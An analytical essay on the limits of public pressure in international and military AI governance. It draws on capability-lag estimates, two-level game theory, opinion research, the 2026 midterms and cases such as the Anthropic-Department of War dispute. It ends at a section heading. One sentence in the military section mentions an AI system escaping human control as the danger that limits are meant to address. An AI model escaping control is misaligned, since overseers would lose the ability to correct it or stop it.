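# Limits of public pressure where AI governance is international or authoritarian

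## The argument that public pressure cannot reach the decisions that matter

Much of the debate over AI governance concerns whether governments should slow or cap the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Those who want a cap have campaigned mainly in democracies, where they can march, write to legislators and ask candidates for pledges. But nearly all frontier systems come from companies in the United States and China, and China holds no competitive national elections. Critics object that voters cannot influence most of the people who would have to agree to and enforce a worldwide limit.

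The objection contrasts mass mobilization with elite persuasion. Mass mobilization means organizing large numbers of citizens to press decision-makers through votes, letters, protest or boycott, as PauseAI does in campaigning for an international pause. Elite persuasion means changing the views of leaders, officials and their trusted advisers through direct contact and argument. Across borders, it often happens in meetings that diplomats sort into tracks. Track 1 talks are between officials, like the dialogue on AI that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. Track 2 talks include only private experts, who can raise ideas their governments are not yet willing to endorse. A track 1 meeting may not involve persuasion, since the officials may be bargaining with no intention of changing their views. Elite persuasion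 also happens outside these tracks, as when a scientist briefs a senator.

### The argument in premises

In steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Limiting frontier AI requires the consent of every state able to build it.
2. China is one of those states.
3. China's leaders do not face voters.
4. Diplomats and security agencies, who would negotiate and police a limit, are largely out of voters' reach even in democracies.
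5. Therefore a worldwide limit must rest on elite persuasion.

All four premises are empirical. The second and third are plain facts, and the fourth is a matter of degree. The first is doubtful because its truth depends on how long the limit has to last and how far ahead the leading country is.

Line 5 is a logical inference that needs two assumptions the list leaves out. The first is that the public cannot move anyone whom voters cannot punish. An unelected government that gives way for fear of unrest would be a counterexample. The second is that, without voters, persuasion is the only way left to influence a government. This is clearly false, because a government may sign an agreement in response to an offer or a threat without changing its view of the underlying danger.

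### How far behind China is

Chinese AI developers trail American ones by much less than five years. With a lag that long, the US government could impose a long limit at home and worry about China later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. As of December 3, 2026, that had happened 93 days earlier. The scores come from a progress index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368. Such figures go out of date quickly. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that.

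Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That average covers several years, so it describes the period better than the present. In hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist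 Party, points to a slightly shorter lag and says that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) could build software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before.

Late-2026 estimates put the American lead at about three to seven months, depending on the skill and how it is measured. They leave out unreleased models, so the true lead is probably longer. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

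These figures are also all backward-looking, meaning that they measure the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Someone weighing a halt by the US alone needs the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes the two gaps and estimates both. In July 2026, it put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months, using Epoch AI's general capability index, and the forward-looking gap at about 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement in April. Using the trend lines of the two fastest Chinese companies lowered the forward-looking estimate to between eight and nine months.

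Even those forecasts may have overestimated the lag. By November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates within a point of Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because it uses Artificial Analysis's scale, and scaling01 found that Artificial Analysis's main index shows a much smaller Chinese lag than Epoch AI's.

On these numbers, if only American companies halted, Chinese developers would catch up in between five months and a year. It could take longer if the House committees are right in finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, because Chinese developers would slow down once they had nothing new to copy. Premise 1 is therefore false for a pause of a few months, which the US could impose by itself because every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. It is close to true for a limit that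 has to hold for years, unless the countries that control the supply of advanced chips can keep them from China.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that some restraints benefit any military that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. Amir's examples are crisis hotlines and a rule requiring a human to authorize lethal force. However, neither would impose the limits on frontier AI that the campaigns want.

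### Who takes the decisions, and whether voters can punish them

"The decisions that matter" belong to several groups of people, and voters' hold over them varies a good deal.

| Who decides | What they decide | Can voters punish them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Whether to train and release the next model | No, though in the US customers, courts and legislators can |
| US president | Whether to open talks, what to offer, whether to sign | In a first term, yes; in a second, only through the president's party |
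| US Congress | Laws, budgets and, in the Senate, consent to treaties | Yes: House members every two years, senators every six |
| US negotiators and security agencies | Detailed terms, and judgments about whether China complies | Not directly; the president can dismiss their heads and Congress can cut their budgets |
| Chinese Communist Party leadership | Whether China accepts any limit at all | No |
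| Chinese ministries and security agencies | China's negotiating position, and enforcement against Chinese companies | No; they answer to the Party |
| Ratifying bodies | Final approval of a treaty | In the US Senate, yes; in the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, no |

The table fully supports premise 3 and partly supports premise 4. Unelected American officials can have large powers, but they work for elected ones. Amir recalls that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Voters had not chosen the officials who gave that order, but they had elected the president, who could have dismissed them.

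American voters have the most influence over a treaty at ratification. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. A president can avoid the vote by signing an executive agreement instead, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

### The two-level game

A table of who can punish whom leaves out one way the public in one country can affect the government of another: through negotiations between governments. The standard account, political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), describes a leader in international talks as playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the first, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second. A deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam calls all the deals that would win approval at the home table the "win-set". A plainer name is the leader's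 acceptable range, meaning the deals the leader could accept and get approved at home. Two countries can agree only where their ranges overlap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only open question in a US-China treaty is how many data center inspections each side must allow every year. The Senate insists on at least six, but China's security agencies will accept no more than four, so no deal is possible even if both presidents want one. If American voters want a treaty enough to press their senators to settle for three, a deal at three or four becomes possible. If the same voters distrust China and press for ten, a deal becomes even harder to reach. In both cases, public pressure in the United States affects the chances of a treaty without reaching any Chinese official.

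Putnam notes that a wider range of acceptable deals makes agreement more likely, but that a narrow range helps a negotiator bargain, a point that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. A stubborn public can win better terms this way, but it can also cause the talks to fail.

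The need for approval at home can also make a government's promises worthless. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for a government that fails to deliver because it cannot win that approval, as distinct from one that cheats. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. If Chinese negotiators expected Congress to reject an AI treaty too, they would have little reason to concede anything for it. Visible public support in the US would make the American promise easier to believe.

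China's leader also has to negotiate at home over international agreements. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs, formal or informal. He says it need not be democratic, and gives the example of the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. He also criticizes an earlier model of US-Soviet relations for assuming that Soviet leaders faced no domestic constraint. Premise 3 could lead to the same mistake about China. Even without voters, its leader faces ministries, the military and rival officials, any of whom may want a deal or want to stop one.

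Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, shows what such insiders can do with foreign pressure. At the summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the US agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan agreed to make new efforts toward 7 percent growth. Inside each government, a minority already favored the policy that the other countries were demanding but had been losing the argument. Some American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to push harder on US oil imports. Putnam concludes that the minorities would very probably have failed without the foreign demands, and that the demands would have failed without the minorities. All three countries were democracies, so applying the lesson to China is conjecture. But the mechanism depends on divisions inside a government, which can exist without elections.

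### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that "a worldwide limit must rest on elite persuasion" can mean that persuasion is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it is the best use of additional time or money. People who argue for one of these often offer evidence for another.

The premises come closest to supporting the claim that persuasion is necessary. If China's leaders think the danger is slight, somebody probably has to change their minds, because a government is unlikely to accept little in return for giving up a technology it connects with its own survival. But persuasion may not be necessary, since a good enough offer might work without it, and so might an accident that makes the danger undeniable.

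Nothing in the premises shows that convincing leaders would be enough, and the two-level game counts against it, since two fully convinced presidents could sign a treaty that the Senate then rejects. Distrust is another obstacle. Amir, a contributor to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that the US would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that China was honoring it, or that China would stop while American firms held a lead. Officials on both sides could be convinced of the danger and still refuse for those reasons. The Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reported in September that the two countries kept racing to build more powerful models even as they voiced concerns of their own. This is only weak evidence that convinced officials would refuse, because governments can voice concerns that they do not hold very strongly.

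The third reading concerns where extra effort would help most, and knowing whose agreement is necessary does not settle that. Suppose a treaty needs both China's leadership and the US Senate, and that China would agree with probability 0.6 and the Senate, independently, with probability 0.1. The chance of a treaty is then 0.06. A year of work that raises China's probability by 0.05 raises the chance of a treaty to 0.065. The same increase in the Senate's probability raises it to 0.09, a gain six times as large. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the work would help more in China, even though China's agreement would be no more necessary than before.

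## Whether voters can move a democracy's foreign policy on AI

Whether voters can influence an elected government's foreign policy is open to dispute, even though critics of mass campaigns accept that voters can influence elected governments in general. Most people follow foreign affairs only loosely, governments conduct much of their diplomacy in secret, and few voters choose a candidate for a position on arms control. If public pressure doesn't work on foreign policy, a campaign for an AI treaty will fail in Washington regardless of what China does.

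### Whose views officials share

Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, compared the public's influence with that of other groups. They used surveys from 1974 to 2002 in which the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations asked ordinary Americans, business executives, union leaders, foreign-policy experts and government officials many of the same questions. They then tested which group's views best predicted officials' views, controlling for the views of the other groups. Internationally oriented business leaders were the strongest predictor and experts the second strongest, though business may influence the experts too. Labor had a smaller effect, and the general public had considerably less effect than business or experts, except under particular conditions. The ranking was much the same when they used each group's earlier views to predict officials' later ones, which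 helps to show whether officials were following a group or leading it.

This method tests whether the public gets its way when it disagrees with elites. If support for a policy rises by ten points among citizens, executives and officials alike, nobody can tell whom the officials were following. When two groups' views usually move together, a statistical model can easily attribute one group's influence to the other. The study may therefore understate the public's effect, but it gives little reason to expect officials to side with voters against business and the experts.

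Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher controls what participants are told about public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, with an invented crisis in which gunmen had come through a tunnel from Lebanon, some had escaped back, and the government was considering a raid on their bases. The legislators were randomly assigned to read either that more than 75 percent of voters supported the raid or that the same share opposed it, and that citizens were demonstrating and writing letters to express that view. Those who read that the public was in favor were more willing to attack. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

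The sample was small. The researchers found contact details for 288 current and former members, and 87 of them answered, according to their *Supplementary Information*. About three-quarters of the 87 had already left the Knesset, so they no longer had a seat to lose, although 43 percent had been ministers or deputy ministers. With some 43 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more about one time in six, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Every group in the experiment read something about public opinion, so the results cannot show whether support emboldened the legislators or opposition restrained them. They also cannot separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the polls.

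In an experiment on members of the British House of Commons, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) also found that information about public opinion shifted politicians' own foreign-policy preferences. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a 2025 article in the *European Journal of International Security*, extends the result to nuclear weapons. Its participants were British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none. The effect was weaker when the scenario involved retaliation for a nuclear attack. If officials come to see the AI race as a response to a Chinese threat, public opinion may likewise have a weaker effect on them, though this is a guess.

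Jacobs and Page found little public influence where the experimenters found some, mostly because the experiments tested conditions that strongly favored the public. The Israeli legislators read a scenario with a three-to-one majority, crowds in the street, extensive news coverage, no business lobby, and a security establishment (the military and intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them) divided over what to do. Jacobs and Page averaged over many questions, most of which few citizens were following, and included executive-branch officials as well as legislators. The findings are compatible if the public has little influence on a typical foreign-policy question and a good deal more on a prominent one where the experts are split.

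AI resembles the Israeli scenario in that it is well publicized and experts disagree about it, but unlike that scenario, it has a business lobby. All of these studies recorded what officials said in a survey, not what they decided, and officials give up nothing by going along with the public there.

Outside an experiment, officials also have to guess what the public wants. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 members of the foreign-policy elite with 13,687 ordinary Americans in paired surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. If they make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate support for an international agreement, and a campaign could gain something just by showing them good polls.

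Responsive officials do not always help people who want limits on AI. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024) argues that public opinion has shaped major American security decisions, including the decision to go to the moon, and will matter more for technologies that people use every day. But it also finds that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary is competing with their country in technology. The evidence for this comes from Britain, Taiwan and Israel, so it may not carry over to the US. If it does, a government that is responsive to voters might race harder to develop AI.

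### Routes from opinion to policy

Tomz and colleagues distinguish responsiveness, in which officeholders change course because they fear voters, from selection, in which voters replace them. To test selection, they asked Israelis and Americans to choose between invented parties or candidates whose policies and personal traits varied at random. Security policy mattered to these choices as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender or experience. But the Israeli respondents saw the two parties side by side in a table and had to say where they differed before choosing, which is help that voters don't get in real campaigns.

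To change policy through elections, voters also need parties that disagree, and the American parties hardly disagree on most AI questions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat had similar scores on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97. A voter who wanted an AI treaty with China could not have advanced it in 2026 just by choosing a party.

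Congress can sometimes set foreign policy against a president's wishes. In 1986, after years of campus protests and divestment campaigns, it imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto, with many Republicans voting against him. This is one of the clearest victories a mass campaign has won in American foreign policy. However, Congress can impose sanctions by itself. It can pass laws, refuse money and hold hearings, but it cannot negotiate with China, and it has no practical way to make an unwilling president do so.

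If a president does negotiate a treaty, the Senate's two-thirds rule makes it slow to win approval by replacing senators. Suppose 40 of the 100 senators favor an AI treaty and 60 oppose it. Only about a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so if the opponents are spread evenly, about 20 of them face voters next time. Replacing all 20 with supporters would still leave the treaty seven votes short of the 67 it needs. Replacing senators would therefore take at least two elections, which is a long time in AI. To go faster, a campaign has to change the minds of sitting senators, including some who will not face voters for years.

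The US Senate can reject a treaty that most Americans support. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that a large majority of Americans supported the treaty. Senators could safely ignore that majority because few people were going to choose a candidate based on the issue.

Most US international agreements are executive agreements, which avoid that rule. Some go to both houses of Congress for approval by ordinary majorities, as the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles did. Others rest on the president's own authority. A 1961 law bars the US from taking on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with Congress's authorization. Whether a frontier AI model counts as an armament is an open question.

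If the president acts alone, the public loses its best opportunity to influence the outcome, and a campaign has only the president to persuade. It may have to persuade the next president too, because a successor can reverse the decision. The US joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

### Wide concern and deciding votes

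Polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how much Americans care about AI, depending on the question. AP-NORC asked about the pace of development in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). A September Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), asked about human survival. A Gallup survey cited by Newsweek asked about data centers. Other pollsters tried to measure how much AI influenced people's votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC News poll, and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports post-election findings from the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

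| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Gallup | Oppose an AI data center in their own community | about 70% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| CBS News | Data centers were a major factor in their vote | over 50% |
| NBC News | AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
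| Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

These numbers are consistent because a voter can have many worries and several "major factors" but only one top issue. A senator wants to know how many votes a position would gain or lose. If three million people vote in a state, and 1 percent of them decide on AI alone and favor a treaty by three to one, the candidate who backs the treaty gets 22,500 of those votes and the opponent gets 7,500. The net gain of 15,000 votes is half a percentage point, which could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close. To have real influence, the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast would have to produce a constituency, meaning a group of citizens that politicians can identify, count and expect to remember the issue.

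Data centers came closer to producing one than any other AI issue. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November, passing 27 against them and defeating 13 that would have helped build them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line stances on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. One of them, Leading the Future, had started with about $100 million. So although Jacobs and Page found business to be the strongest influence on officials' views, its spending did not decide this election.

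It is harder to say whether data centers changed who won. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. To tell whether that hurt them, we would need the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If it was also 13 in 15, the label made no difference. Republicans were also losing for many other reasons. CBS News reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but most Republicans also did not want one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not.

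Reason attributes that last result to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, so that attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. If so, voters can change policy without changing who wins. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that the shifts were signs of growing public resistance, but had not seen either governor's private polling.

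Even so, the data center revolt is a poor model for a treaty campaign. In a local ballot measure, voters decide a single question, so they can act on a mild preference without giving up anything else they want. The US has no national referendum, so voters who want a treaty have to weigh it against every other reason for choosing a senator. The motives differ too. People objected to higher electricity bills and water use, and some in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Stopping construction in one county addresses most of those complaints without requiring anything of China.

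### What Congress has done with the concern

Before the election, public alarm produced many bills but no floor votes in either chamber. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to senators, none of these proposals was moving.

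The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
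- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The FRONTIER Act has become less friendly to the industry and lost its Republican lead sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored and Trahan cosponsored. That version was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws standing, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Only the SAFE AI Act has a backer from each party, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any of these bills would still need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to become law.

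All three are domestic laws. They could make an international limit easier to keep, since a government that can halt its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation, but a senator can vote for all three without taking a position on a deal with China. Within AI policy, Congress already takes a hard line on China over chips. Hashim and colleagues describe members of both parties attacking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in December over the diversion of the company's chips to China. This public and congressional pressure pushes foreign policy toward denying China the technology. Some supporters of a treaty also want that, for leverage, but favoring it does not commit anyone to the treaty.

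### Signs of a changed position

Politicians give up almost nothing by adopting a campaign's language. Speeches about the danger of AI, or a nonbinding resolution like the one the House passed for a nuclear freeze in 1983, show that they have noticed public concern. The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 go further, but they don't bind any foreign government.

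A statement of what the US is prepared to give up would be better evidence. A senator can say "We should work with China on AI safety" without committing to anything. A campaign can count a more specific commitment, such as "I would vote for a treaty that caps American training runs, if inspectors can check China's," toward the 67 votes it would need with every senator present. These statements are most informative when they come from senators whose party or president disagrees with them, as the Republicans who overrode Reagan's veto showed.

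Budgets and negotiating instructions are harder to fake than speeches. If Congress funds ways to verify an AI agreement, or the president authorizes negotiators to discuss a cap they had previously refused to consider, policy has changed as well as rhetoric. The instructions usually stay secret, so outsiders may have to infer them from what the negotiators propose.

A campaign would still need evidence that it caused the change, because a new Chinese model or a serious accident could move the same officials in the same month. One rough check is to compare senators who faced heavy campaigning with similar senators who did not, or senators about to face voters with those who have five years left in their terms. Public pressure is a likely explanation if only the first group in each comparison moved. If both groups moved together, the cause was more likely something they all saw, perhaps a briefing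 or the accident itself. It also matters whether senators keep their new position after the demonstrations stop and the election is over, since a treaty that takes years to negotiate will need their support when the text arrives.

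## Whether public pressure reaches military and intelligence agencies

A president and 67 senators could approve an AI treaty that exempts the armed forces and intelligence agencies. European governments have already written a similar exemption into AI law. Such a treaty would do little about the danger that most worries supporters of a limit, because an AI system that escapes human control is no safer in a military laboratory than in a company's. A campaign for a limit therefore also has to reach military and intelligence agencies, either directly or through the politicians and companies they depend on.

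### What shields the agencies

Voters cannot object to a program they have never heard of, and American officials who reveal a classified one can go to prison. The US government publishes the total budget for its main intelligence program, $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, but not what the money buys. Members of Congress can learn more, but the president may limit disclosure of the most sensitive covert actions to eight of the 535 members. Those eight cannot tell their constituents or even most of their colleagues, who have to vote without that information.

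Legislators who do have the facts still have a reason to defer to the agencies. If a senator blocks a program and an attack follows, voters will blame the senator, but nobody will thank the senator for any abuses that blocking it prevented.

Secrecy makes it hard to challenge military and intelligence agencies in court because it hides the evidence. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and activists challenged a US surveillance law but could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, because only the government knew whether it had. The Supreme Court therefore dismissed their case.

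Elected officials still have power over military and intelligence agencies, but public pressure usually has to go through someone with access to the agencies' secrets, who may not want to pass that pressure on.

### What AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in any group of democracies, but it exempts military and national security uses. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone sells, deploys or uses them "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. A later EU text on the Council of Europe's convention describes a companion clause, which exempts systems from outside the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for such purposes.

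The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells one system to an intelligence agency and to hospitals, the Act covers the hospitals' use and not the agency's. *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the Act, applies the exemption even to a system built for civilians and later put to military use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which revised the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but not the exemption.

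The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, has three relevant exclusions:

- **National security, Article 3(2).** A country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.
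- **Research and development, Article 3(3).** The treaty does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Defense, Article 3(4).** The treaty does not apply to "matters relating to national defence".

The defense exclusion is unconditional. The European Commission (2025) traces it to the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defense from the organization's work, so no campaign over this treaty alone could have removed it.

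The AI Act's exemption for national security was a political choice. European digital-rights groups campaigned against a blanket exemption and lost, though they never had a mass movement behind them. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law, and a future ruling or the blurred line between national and public security could limit its effect. Even so, a campaign could win a law as strict as the AI Act without affecting a military AI program.

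### Sentinel, the Church Committee and Maven

In 1967 the US government announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed missiles meant to stop a small Chinese missile attack. The Army wanted many of the sites close to large cities, so it had to disclose locations, acquire land and hold public meetings. Residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear warheads nearby, and physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, helped explain the risks. In February 1969, less than three weeks after President Nixon took office, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird suspended the work.

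In March Nixon announced a successor, Safeguard, which moved the defensive missiles to thinly populated parts of North Dakota and Montana, where they would first protect nuclear missile silos. Congress could have refused to fund it, but a Senate amendment to block deployment failed on a 50–50 tie in August.

It is uncertain how much of this the residents caused. A new administration would probably have reviewed Sentinel anyway, and many scientists and senators thought it would not work. The Army had also kept nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles near American cities since 1958 with much less opposition, so living near warheads was not enough to cause protests on that scale. In 1969 experts were telling residents what was coming, and the Vietnam War had probably made residents less willing to trust the Army.

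A leak led to the Church Committee. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on American antiwar activists. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a committee to investigate, which Senator Frank Church of Idaho chaired. Voters had helped indirectly by electing a heavily Democratic Congress after the Watergate scandal.

One program the committee exposed was SHAMROCK, in which telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including Americans', since 1945. The companies could have refused, but their customers did not know about the program and so could not complain. The NSA ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while the committee was investigating. Both houses of Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law required the government to get warrants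 from a special court for foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

These reforms had been in place for 23 years when President Bush secretly bypassed them after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He authorized the NSA to monitor some Americans' international communications without the required warrants. Newspapers revealed the program four years later, and Congress legalized much of it in 2008.

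Project Maven is the closest of the three to frontier AI. The Defense Department started it in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with software. The public learned of Google's part in March 2018, and about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

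Skilled workers whom Google would have struggled to replace pushed it to leave Project Maven, so the case shows little about what voters can do. Google's withdrawal also did not stop the project. Palantir and other contractors took on the work, and Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

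In 2026 a supplier's management, not only its staff, insisted on limits. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

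On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026), a report on a later ruling.

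Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read a 2018 procurement law to cover any supplier able to alter a product so it stops working, whatever the supplier's motives.

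The appeals judges were openly reluctant to overrule the military. At the hearing, two of them questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April, with the country at war, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

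The public mostly watched while executives, officials and judges made the decisions. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary, exchanged draft contract terms by email for three months. Outsiders took part mainly by filing briefs in support of Anthropic. The docket lists 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic argued its case in public through an essay by Amodei, a newspaper interview and a statement. The government then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it. Lin treated that as evidence of retaliation, while the appeals majority held that the department had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. By either account, the publicity did not persuade the department to accept the limits.

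Anthropic's technical lead may have given it more leverage. Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas even while defending its ban. A department that badly wants one company's product has a reason to compromise, unless other companies can supply something nearly as good.

### What people think of military AI

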